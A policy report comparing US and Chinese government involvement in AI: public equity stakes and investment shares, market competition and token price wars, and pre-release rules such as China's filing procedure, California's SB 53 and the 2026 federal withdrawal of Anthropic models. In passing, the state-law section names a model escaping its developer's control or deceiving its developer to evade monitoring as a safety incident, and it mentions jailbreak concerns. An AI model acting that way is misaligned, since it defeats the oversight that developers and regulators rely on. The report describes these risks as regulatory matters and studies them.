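OpenAI has proposed donating between 1% and 5% of its shares to a Public Wealth Fund, which would share the returns from AI with citizens at no cost to taxpayers. Of the American proposals, this one sounds the most like Chinese practice. OpenAI had discussed it with White House officials for more than a year before it became widely known, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*.

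Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that on 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The idea also has support on the left, where Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a half stake in such companies. Anthropic's position is less clear. Tech Times describes the company as sitting the plan out, while Zhang writes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed similar ideas. Both accounts can be true, since a company may like the principle of a public wealth fund and still decline to hand over its own shares.

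The proposal had become more specific by early July, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to American sovereign funds, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early and noted rising political pressure on the company. There is still no known agreement, and there was no legal mechanism for such a scheme when Stan examined it in June.

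A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's June valuation of $852 billion, which Jernite and colleagues cite. A 5% stake in Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, would bring the total to about $91 billion, eleven times the starting capital of China's national AI fund. That fund's investment in DeepSeek was worth about $150 million.

A company receives no money for a donated share, so the plan would let the US government own far more of the AI industry than it does now without increasing its funding. The Chinese state's investment in DeepSeek, by contrast, gave the company capital it can spend on computing and staff. Zhang argues that the two kinds of stake also serve different strategies. In both countries, a government that owns part of a lab may hesitate to regulate it strictly.

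In 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested something closer to an ordinary subsidy, a federal "backstop" that could help finance the company's computing. If the government guaranteed the loans, lenders would charge less interest and taxpayers would carry part of the risk. The remark caused an outcry, and critics of such schemes now point to the waste and corruption in China's earlier chip funds.

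### The public share of AI money

Neither country has an official total for public spending on AI, so any comparison depends on what is counted. In 2025, the latest year with usable figures for both, private investment in AI companies was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford University's AI Index. For public investment, the table uses the largest new state investment of the year in each country. It includes the full Intel deal, although Intel is only partly an AI company, and at first includes all of China's national AI fund, although the fund will take years to spend its money.

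| 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Public money counted | $8.9 billion (Intel stake) | $8.2 billion (National AI Industry Investment Fund) |
| Public share of the total | 3% | 40% |
| Public share if the fund spends evenly over five years | not applicable | 12% |

The public share is public money divided by total public and private money, so the American figure is 8.9 divided by 294.8. The two governments committed similar amounts, but private investment was about 23 times larger in the United States.

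Spending on data centres and equipment gives a wider measure. Bank of America forecast in mid-2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, with up to 400 billion from government. If government spent the full 400 billion, the public share would be 57% to 67%. In the United States, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta alone made around $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, most of them connected with AI. A generous count of federal money might include the Intel deal, the entire $7 billion cloud bill from 2022, and a rough allowance of $5 billion for civilian and military research, for a total of about $21 billion, or 5% of combined federal and company spending.

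These estimates leave out a good deal:

- **Tax breaks.** The 35% credit for chip plants is probably the largest omission on the American side, and many states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax.
- **Cheap power.** Chinese discounts on electricity are missing, as is the benefit of federal land in the United States.
- **State bank loans.** In January 2025 Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan of finance over five years. That is about $28 billion a year, more than twice the private investment in the table. Companies have to repay loans, so the subsidy is only the part of the interest that a commercial bank would have charged and a state bank did not.

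The private investment figures are also flawed. Some of the Chinese total probably comes from state-backed funds, which would make the true public share higher. In both countries, large technology companies pay for part of their investments in AI labs with computing credits, which are counted as cash in the totals. A more complete count would raise both public shares, most likely China's by more. The exact percentages are unreliable, but China's public share is several times the American one in every version of the calculation.

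### Are the two moving towards each other?

The US and Chinese governments are converging in their choice of policy instruments. In 2023 the US government owned no significant part of any large chip company, but by the end of 2025 it was one of Intel's biggest shareholders. China was already using state shareholdings widely, so it was the US that moved closer to China.

Washington has become more active in AI but is probably paying for a smaller share of it. American private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in 2024, according to the AI Index, and grew 2.6 times in a single year. Federal spending would have had to grow just as fast for the public share to stay level. The Intel deal could not have raised spending that much, because most of the money had already been awarded.

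China's public share may be falling as well. DeepSeek's two rounds in 2026 raised about 155 billion yuan ($23 billion), nearly twice all the private AI investment the table shows for China in 2025. State-linked investors whose contributions are known supplied about 17 billion yuan of that, or 11%. The true state share is higher, because this figure leaves out China Telecom and any state money inside the other funds, but private investors still seem to have provided most of the capital. If this continues, China's public share will fall towards the American one because private investors have become more willing to invest in Chinese AI, not because of American industrial policy. However, one company's funding is weak evidence of a national trend, and DeepSeek is unusually attractive to investors.

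How long the American changes last depends on their legal basis. The chip grants and the tax credit rest on acts of Congress, so a later president could slow the payments but would need Congress to repeal them. The Intel stake rests on an agreement that the administration negotiated, and the next administration could sell the shares. Federal land policy is even easier to reverse. Joe Biden signed an order in January 2025 to open federal sites to AI data centres, and Trump revoked it six months later, though his replacement pursued much the same idea on different terms. Leases and loans already signed would be harder to cancel. Most American support, measured by value, has a basis in law, but the newest part, which most resembles Chinese practice, consists largely of executive deals.

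A later government may still keep these arrangements. Selling the Intel shares would be easy, but governments tend to be reluctant to sell an asset that is rising in value. Support for public ownership of AI also extends from Trump to Sanders. If Congress created a wealth fund that paid money to citizens, abolishing it would be about as unpopular as cutting pensions.

Chinese support can also be temporary, like the one-year subsidies in the CSIS figures. But a Chinese city that stops backing one industry still has its fund, the fund's managers and a Five-Year Plan that sets out what to support next. The US government has no comparable body to manage its shares in AI companies, and so far it has had to negotiate each stake separately.

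## How strongly do AI companies compete in each country?

The state-market model assumes real competition between AI companies. Model developers compete hard in both countries, and in 2026 Chinese and American labs have also been competing for the same customers. The two markets differ more in cloud computing. In the United States, a few cloud companies rent computing power to the leading labs and also own stakes in them. In China, more companies share the cloud market, and city governments pay some of the cloud customers' bills.

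### How central goals become local competition

Beijing's plans include many numbers but few instructions. A January 2026 plan for manufacturing, for example, calls for 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an American Affairs essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, treats these figures as signals of the central government's priorities. Local officials who want promotion need visible results in favoured sectors before their terms end.

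Chinese cities bid against each other for AI companies. A standard computing voucher is worth about $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered as much as $1.1 million. Hangzhou also pays developers 1 million yuan for making a model open source, and 5 million yuan for products with uses in manufacturing.

Officials can also attract companies by regulating them lightly. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, describe how Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis in 2022, before any national law settled who is liable when one crashes. Baidu had more than 400 self-driving taxis there by 2024, the year one of them hit a pedestrian. Cheng and Lim conclude that the Chinese state steers AI companies mostly through money and leniency, and uses commands much less than outsiders assume.

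The drawback is that many cities chase the same industries. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. Some places have specialised. Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province with cheap hydropower, has more than fifty data centres, though their combined computing power is only about a quarter of what the American company xAI has at one site in Memphis. Guizhou began developing cloud computing in 2011, about a decade before the national scheme to send computing work west, although American Affairs credits central planning with pushing western provinces to specialise.

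Local subsidies in China probably keep more AI companies in business than customers alone would support. Government policy therefore creates some of the competition there, which makes the state and market parts of the model harder to separate.

### The firms Beijing did not pick

Between 2017 and 2019, China's science ministry named fifteen "AI National Champions" and assigned each a field, such as self-driving cars for Baidu and medical imaging for Tencent. Cheng and Lim found that ten of the fifteen had no state shareholder and that the state owned 6.17% on average. Those figures understate the state's influence because they cover only parent companies. A fund under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba, and such stakes often come with a veto over major decisions.

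Several of today's leading developers are missing from the list, including ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist in 2019, so nobody could have picked them, but ByteDance was already a large company. Its Doubao chatbot led the consumer market in early 2026 with about 163 million monthly users, according to the Asia Society. The national AI fund invested in DeepSeek only after the company became famous.

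Some of the chosen firms have done well too. Alibaba's Qwen app had 73.5 million daily users on 7 February 2026, close behind Doubao's 78.7 million, according to Caixin Global's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026). But Alibaba had set aside 3 billion yuan for a Lunar New Year giveaway to promote the app, three times Tencent's budget and six times Baidu's. One person told Michigan Public (2026) that they got a free milk tea through a chatbot and never used the chatbot again.

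### Price wars

Developers charge other businesses by the token, a small chunk of text. In May 2026 Xiaomi cut its prices by up to 99%, and in June Tencent's cloud business cut its prices for DeepSeek's V4 models by up to 97.5% (Zhou, *The Price of Intelligence*, 2026). These were the largest cuts on each price list, so most customers probably saved less.

DeepSeek does not seem to be selling at a loss to drive out rivals, although an industry insider told Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) that its prices were approaching the cost of the electricity alone. Prices that low would not cover the cost of its machines. But Zhou reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the company sets prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months. If the equipment lasts five years, it brings in six times what it cost, so about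 83% of the revenue is left after paying for it. That is close to the 82.9% gross margin that The Information reported for January to July. This margin leaves out research and salaries, and most of those months came before the deepest price cuts.

Some of the cuts came from better engineering. A DeepSeek model released in September needs a quarter as much high-speed memory as its predecessor to keep track of a conversation. The company also charges half price outside peak hours to earn revenue from machines that would otherwise be idle.

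Other Chinese companies compete less on price. Moonshot has focused on performance with Kimi K3, which is expensive to run. Renting the hardware costs about $17.70 for a million input tokens and a million output tokens, according to one outside test. Computing power is also scarce. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) reports that the average exchange with a model has grown from about 10,000 tokens to more than 50,000, while some memory chips have more than doubled in price. Companies short of computing power have good reason to raise prices, and some did so earlier in the year.

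American prices have fallen as well. Liu (2026), in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two models by 80% and 20% and that Anthropic dropped a planned increase. The broker Daiwa estimates that average list prices fell by about 31% at OpenAI and 47% at Anthropic between August and early November, according to 智通财经's *大和：中国AI Token价格战或重塑行业价值分配 短期看好IaaS相关企业* (2026). Liu attributes the American cuts to Chinese competition, but the American labs also compete with each other, and models have become cheaper to run.

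A price gap remained in August, when a million output tokens cost $4.40 from Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $10 from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Price per token is an imperfect comparison because a cheaper model may need more tokens or attempts to finish the same job.

### How open weights affect competition

Once a developer publishes a model's weights under a permissive licence, any cloud company can sell access to it. Tencent's June price cut applied to DeepSeek's models, so DeepSeek was competing with Tencent to sell access to DeepSeek's own models. Customers with their own hardware can run a model themselves instead of buying access. Liu describes an entrepreneur in Los Angeles who runs GLM-5.2 on a local server and finds it as good as Claude for about 70% of everyday work. Smaller developers can also build on a rival's model instead of starting from scratch.

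Developers that release open-weight models give up some pricing power in return for wider use, and many hope to make money by installing models and adapting them to particular industries. Jernite and colleagues counted fifteen organisations in China and four in the United States that had published an original open-weight model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025. The count shows how many Chinese groups can build a very large model, but it is a weaker measure of American competition because the leading American labs keep their best models closed.

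Cheap Chinese models are popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there were Chinese. But customers spent more on American models, and Chinese ones took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly thirty kinds of task. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) cautions that OpenRouter attracts buyers who want to be able to switch models. OpenRouter's data also leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and the labs' own chatbots, so the figures probably overstate how much of the wider market has moved to Chinese models.

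### The campaign against "involution"

Chinese officials use the word "involution" for competition that exhausts every company without benefiting any of them. Beijing has campaigned against it since 2025. According to ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, Beijing hopes companies will spend the money they save on research. In September 2026 the market regulator promised to investigate the costs of firms that engage in "malicious" price-cutting, Global Times reported in *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026). If applied strictly, such a policy could end the AI price war.

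China's effort to curb price wars has barely touched AI so far. A commentary in a publication linked to the regulator said the target was poor quality at low prices, and that reasonable discounts could benefit consumers, according to MLex's *China distinguishes legitimate discounting from 'malicious' low-price conduct* (2026). The official method for deciding whether a company sells below cost covers manufacturers, according to Yu's *China Sets Cost Rules to Curb Industrial Price Wars* (2026). If officials extended it to AI, DeepSeek would probably pass a test based on running costs, but a test that also counted training costs would be harder to pass.

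The regulator came closest to intervening on 13 February 2026, when it summoned seven platform companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, over their promotions. The law firm CMS wrote in its *China regulatory update* that the meeting may have been related to the AI giveaways. The steepest token price cuts came three and four months later.

Chinese regulators could do more if they chose. A 2022 revision of China's anti-monopoly law covers the use of data, algorithms and capital to dominate a market. Jernite and colleagues interpret this and later changes as an attempt to stop any single private company from controlling a whole sector. Beijing is therefore trying to limit both dominance and excessive competition, and it has a lot of discretion over how much of each to allow.

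### American labs and their suppliers

Five American companies build general-purpose models at or near the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. China has about as many, with DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu. Both counts depend on how close to the frontier a company must be to qualify. The best American models are still ahead of the best Chinese ones.

American labs rely on a small group of suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had roughly 63% of the world cloud market at the end of 2024, according to Jernite and colleagues. These companies have also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, partly by exchanging computing credits for shares. A lab can spend such credits only on the investor's machines, so changing supplier means giving up any unspent credits. Google is in an especially strong position, since it owns part of Anthropic, sells it computing and competes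 with it. Most American labs also depend on Nvidia's chips, though Google designs its own.

China's cloud market is less concentrated. Alibaba is the largest provider of AI cloud services, but ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu all have substantial shares.

American antitrust authorities work mostly through lawsuits. The Justice Department has sued Google, and the Federal Trade Commission has sued Amazon. The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, restricts the use of competitors' data to train pricing models. Jernite and colleagues find that American remedies in cases about platform power have changed companies' conduct without breaking them up. The Federal Trade Commission has also studied the partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs, but the study does not require any changes to them.

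### Does political access decide who wins?

In an opinion essay for UnHerd, Rapley (2025) argues that America's richest businesspeople now use the state to limit competition, while the Chinese Communist Party keeps its market competitive by curbing any tycoon who becomes too powerful. There is some evidence for the claim about America. Cheng and Lim cite a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that more than thirty people with ties to companies such as SpaceX, Tesla and the defence firm Anduril had taken jobs since January 2025 in agencies that regulate or buy from those companies.

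These appointments show that some companies have unusual access, but political favour has not so far determined which AI lab leads. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models for a time in 2026. The company was still worth more than OpenAI that June, and one of its models topped several rankings in August. Access may matter more for government contracts, permits and export licences than for model quality. The government's power to suspend a model also threatens any lab that falls out of favour.

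Rapley describes China too favorably. Cheng and Lim cite a study of the country's hundred largest private companies, which found that only five founders or controlling owners had no formal ties to the party-state. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat on a national advisory body to lobby for rules that would help self-driving cars, in which Baidu had invested heavily. Another study, covering 2007 to 2018, found that companies spent more on entertainment and donations when their local leaders changed. Political connections matter in both countries, and in China companies have to maintain them with local officials as well as the central government.

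### How the two markets compare

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Developers at or near the frontier, late 2026 | About 5 | About 5 |
| Publishers of very large open-weight models since January 2025 | 4 | 15 |
| Price per million output tokens, August 2026 | $10 (Claude Sonnet 5) | $4.40 (GLM-5.2) |
| Models among OpenRouter's ten most used, August 2026 | 2 | 8 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
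| Value of one leading lab, June 2026 | $965 billion (Anthropic) | $59 billion (DeepSeek) |
| Large AI-related companies' share of stock-market value, June 2026 | About 38% | About 23% |

The last row is from Jernite and colleagues, who counted the largest private labs as if they were publicly listed. It measures how much investors' money depends on AI in each country, not how many companies compete to sell it.

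Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates that the index for language-model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. Over that period, OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13%. OpenAI accounted for 4,225 points (65 squared) of the 2023 score, so most of the fall came from its shrinking share. The calculation puts American and Chinese companies in a single market, so it cannot show which country's market is more competitive. But it suggests that buyers who can use both countries' models have much more choice than in 2023.

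"Market competition on top" fairly describes the sale of AI models in both countries. In each, the leading companies have had to cut prices, and firms without the government's favour have become leaders. The phrase fits American cloud computing less well, because three companies dominate it and own stakes in the labs they supply. In China it fits both models and cloud computing, provided that "market" still applies where companies survive on city subsidies and regulators could restrict prices.

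The case for convergence is weaker on competition. Both countries have several serious developers, but Beijing writes rules in advance to keep any one company from dominating, while Washington mostly sues afterwards and leaves the industry's structure alone. The two markets have become more closely connected since 2023, as Chinese models have put pressure on American prices, but the two governments have not started treating their leading companies more alike.

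## What must a company do before releasing a model in each country?

A company that wanted to sell the public a new frontier model in China, for example a general-purpose chatbot that can also find flaws in software, would go through a filing procedure that dates from 2023 and deals mostly with what the model writes. To sell the same model in the United States, it would publish safety documents under state law. Since June 2026, it would also have to find out whether the federal government objects to the release.

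### Filing the model in China

China's main rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services for the public in China, so a company can train a model, test it and use it in its own offices without filing anything. It must file once it plans a public service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". According to Jernite and colleagues, this phrase covers chatbots, search engines, shopping apps and the large content platforms. The company has to file for a popular chatbot even if the model behind it is weak.

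The company makes two filings with the CAC. The first is an algorithm filing, which predates today's chatbots and also covers recommendation feeds and rankings. The company describes how its algorithm works so that regulators can look for discrimination, false content and "information cocoons", the Chinese term for echo chambers. It must then display its filing number on the service, link to the public record and explain the algorithm's basic principles to users.

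The second filing applies to large language models and requires much more information. The company tells the CAC how many parameters the model has, how it is built and what logic governs its answers. It lists the sources of its training data, shows that it obtained the data legally, explains how it filtered out harmful material, and reports the ratio of domestic to foreign data. It also carries out a security self-assessment, in which it gives the model sensitive prompts and checks the answers against "Socialist Core Values", national security and social stability.

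China's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical requirements for the self-assessment in a technical document of February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard. The document names 31 risks in five groups: violations of socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive uses such as medicine. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering these risks and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The model passes if at least 90% of its answers are acceptable.

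Two further tests cover the model's refusals. In the first, the company collects at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. In the second, the company collects at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on Chinese history and the political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5%. A company therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot decline every question about politics. Officials also try the model themselves.

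The algorithm rules give the CAC 30 working days to act once it has complete papers. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the model filing, which goes first to a provincial office and then to the national one. Either office can ask for changes, and developers usually allow several months. An app that runs on someone else's filed model needs only a simpler local registration. Filing delays launches, but it has let hundreds of competing products onto the market. The CAC had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year (about 20 a month), and 346 by the end of March 2025.

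In China, the company must also build in labels before launch. Rules in force since September 2025 require visible or audible notices on many kinds of AI-generated content and a hidden label in each file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn their users. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time but does not add another approval before release. It provides for state support for research and computing and closer monitoring of risks, and it raises the maximum fine for the most serious security breaches to 10 million yuan.

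The model's ability to find software flaws would get less attention in this procedure than its answers about Taiwan. None of the five groups of risks in the 2024 document covers hacking ability, assistance with biological weapons or loss of human control. The same standards committee discusses these dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 and expanded a year later, but the framework is guidance and sets no test that a model must pass before filing. CAC officials who know a model's design and have tried it out could still raise a cyber risk on their own initiative.

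Future Chinese law may go further. ChinaFile describes three draft AI laws by legal scholars who hope to influence legislation. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' draft would hold developers liable for inadequate safety testing. It would also require companies that sell AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) to let users withdraw permission and stop the agent. These drafts have no official status, but a 2019 scholars' draft resembled the privacy law China adopted two years later.

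### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish a report in which they summarise their risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. After launch, they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

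New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and allows 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state examines the model itself or has to approve its release. State lawmakers deliberately retreated from California's vetoed 2024 bill. The Carnegie Endowment noted in July 2025 that they responded to the fight over that bill by focusing on transparency and asking for less on liability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks.

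The state laws cover many dangers that the Chinese self-assessment omits. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model giving expert help with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring can also count as a safety incident under the state laws.

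The weakness of the approach is that the company largely sets its own standards, so a developer can comply by publishing a thin framework and following it. Another Californian law requires developers to summarise their training data, and Jernite and colleagues describe compliance with it as often formal rather than substantive, giving OpenAI's summary as an example. Elon Musk's xAI has challenged that law and Colorado's AI Act in court, and the US Justice Department has intervened in the Colorado case.

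### Federal attempts to override the states

The Justice Department's involvement is part of a wider campaign against state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against those that conflict with the administration's lighter approach. The order told White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal framework that would override state laws. The final version limited that request after many members of Congress, including Republicans, objected to a leaked draft, Morrison Foerster (2025) reported. The Commerce Department was also supposed to list the most "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, and Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* named Colorado and California as the likely main targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies had to keep preparing to comply.

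In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have set federal rules in exchange for suspending state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal proposal so far on frontier safety, but judged that its preemption was so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

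### Federal testing and the June order

Federal testing was voluntary at first. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models before release since 2024, and many of the other leading labs joined in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the public could not see the results under the early agreements.

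After Mythos alarmed officials in April 2026, the White House began to want more than this. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, sets out a process for models with advanced cyber abilities. The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), would take our company through these steps:

1. The company asks the government whether its unreleased model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of cyber abilities.
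2. If the model is covered, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The company and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical systems such as banks and power grids.

The 30 days come before the release to partners. The order sets no length for the partner stage that follows, so the public might wait much longer than a month. An unsigned draft from May allowed the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

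All three steps are voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance" and that it gives nobody rights enforceable in court. The Congressional Research Service warned that the process would miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out or if the government defined covered models too narrowly. The order's classified test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

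### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department took a much more forceful step ten days later, on 12 June, when it directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company therefore cut off all users, including Americans. LBC reported that Amazon's cloud service withdrew the models in all regions at Anthropic's request.

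A US official confirmed that the letter came from Commerce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the department did not publish it or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that Commerce most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one to bar every foreigner from a product that was previously free of controls.

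The government was worried about jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safety controls. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Some observers suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which the Defense Department had designated a supply-chain risk in February. But even Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which harshly criticizes the episode, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was without seeing the letter or the evidence behind it.

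Anthropic negotiated the return of its models. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let it restore some access to Mythos 5, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in a letter, according to Fortune (2026). The controls ended on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. Lutnick's public explanation was that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to a later report in Fortune (2026). Other developers could not learn from this what requirements their own models would have to meet.

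In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### GPT-5.6 and licensing without a licence

On 26 June, while the Anthropic models were still under controls, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners. It had planned a general release but limited the launch at the government's request and told the government who the partners were. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default", RANE (2026) reported. On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

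Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the OpenAI case showed the policy applied to the whole industry, not only to Anthropic. In Lee's account, releasing a model now required government consent in practice, although no law required a licence. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already argued, when Trump signed the June order, that the voluntary programme was really involuntary. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, reaches the same conclusion, reasoning that after 12 June every developer knew what might follow if it refused a request.

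Two cases in one month are limited evidence of a permanent system, and OpenAI formally agreed to its delay. But the administration kept building the process. In early August it reportedly finished the framework that the June order had called for and declined to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, asks which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. These questions were still open in mid-October. By December the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year.

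Critics disagree about what is wrong with the arrangement. RANE warns that delays could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (quoted by PYMNTS from Politico) and blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so never hired the experts they needed. The Center for American Progress worries most about favouritism. It argues that under secret rules, a president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. It does not claim that either has happened.

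The arrangement also has a weak legal foundation. An earlier Just Security analysis of the June order argued that courts would quickly stop any mandatory permit scheme without a basis in statute. So far the administration has avoided that test. It asked OpenAI for a delay, which left no order to challenge, and it dealt with Anthropic under an existing export statute. That statute also exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court, so a company would have to rely mainly on constitutional arguments.

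One such argument is free speech, particularly for open-weight models, because releasing one means publishing a file. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing scheme either way. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. If that is right, Washington could hold back a closed model like GPT-5.6 more easily than an open one, even though nobody can recall an open model after its release.

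### Three bills in Congress

Congress could replace this improvised system with a law. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Two other proposals appeared around the beginning of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the June draft.

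| Proposal | What our company would face |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations check the model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations check the model, and the company needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company test the model against federal standards, before the company uses it internally as well as before release |

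MONITOR would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. SAFE, which goes furthest, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and let CAISI require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this power would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost at once. SAFE is the only one of the three bills with support from both parties, though only one Republican backs it.

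### The two paths side by side

| | China | California and New York | US federal practice since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 2023 Interim Measures and filing rules | State statutes | A voluntary order, backed by export-control law |
| Trigger | A public service that could influence opinion | Computing used in training, and company revenue | Cyber abilities, by a classified test |
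| Purpose | Control of content, social stability, lawful data | Catastrophic risks | Cybersecurity and national security |
| Transparency | Published rules and lists of accepted services | Published company frameworks and reports | Unpublished framework and directive |
| Appeal | Suits against agencies are possible but unattractive | Ordinary courts | Mainly constitutional claims |

Officials in both the US and China now see the most advanced models before the public does and can delay their release, which is one important way the two countries have grown alike. A company seeking to release a model in either country would give officials technical information, wait for an answer and possibly make changes.

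The two countries test for different risks, however, so a model could pass easily in one and fail in the other. A harmless chatbot that spoke freely about Chinese politics would fail China's tests but not concern the NSA, while a politically obedient model with excellent hacking skills might pass China's content tests and alarm US officials. Under the test for release rules set out at the start, checks on different risks count against convergence. That would change if China added cyber and biological tests to its filing procedure.

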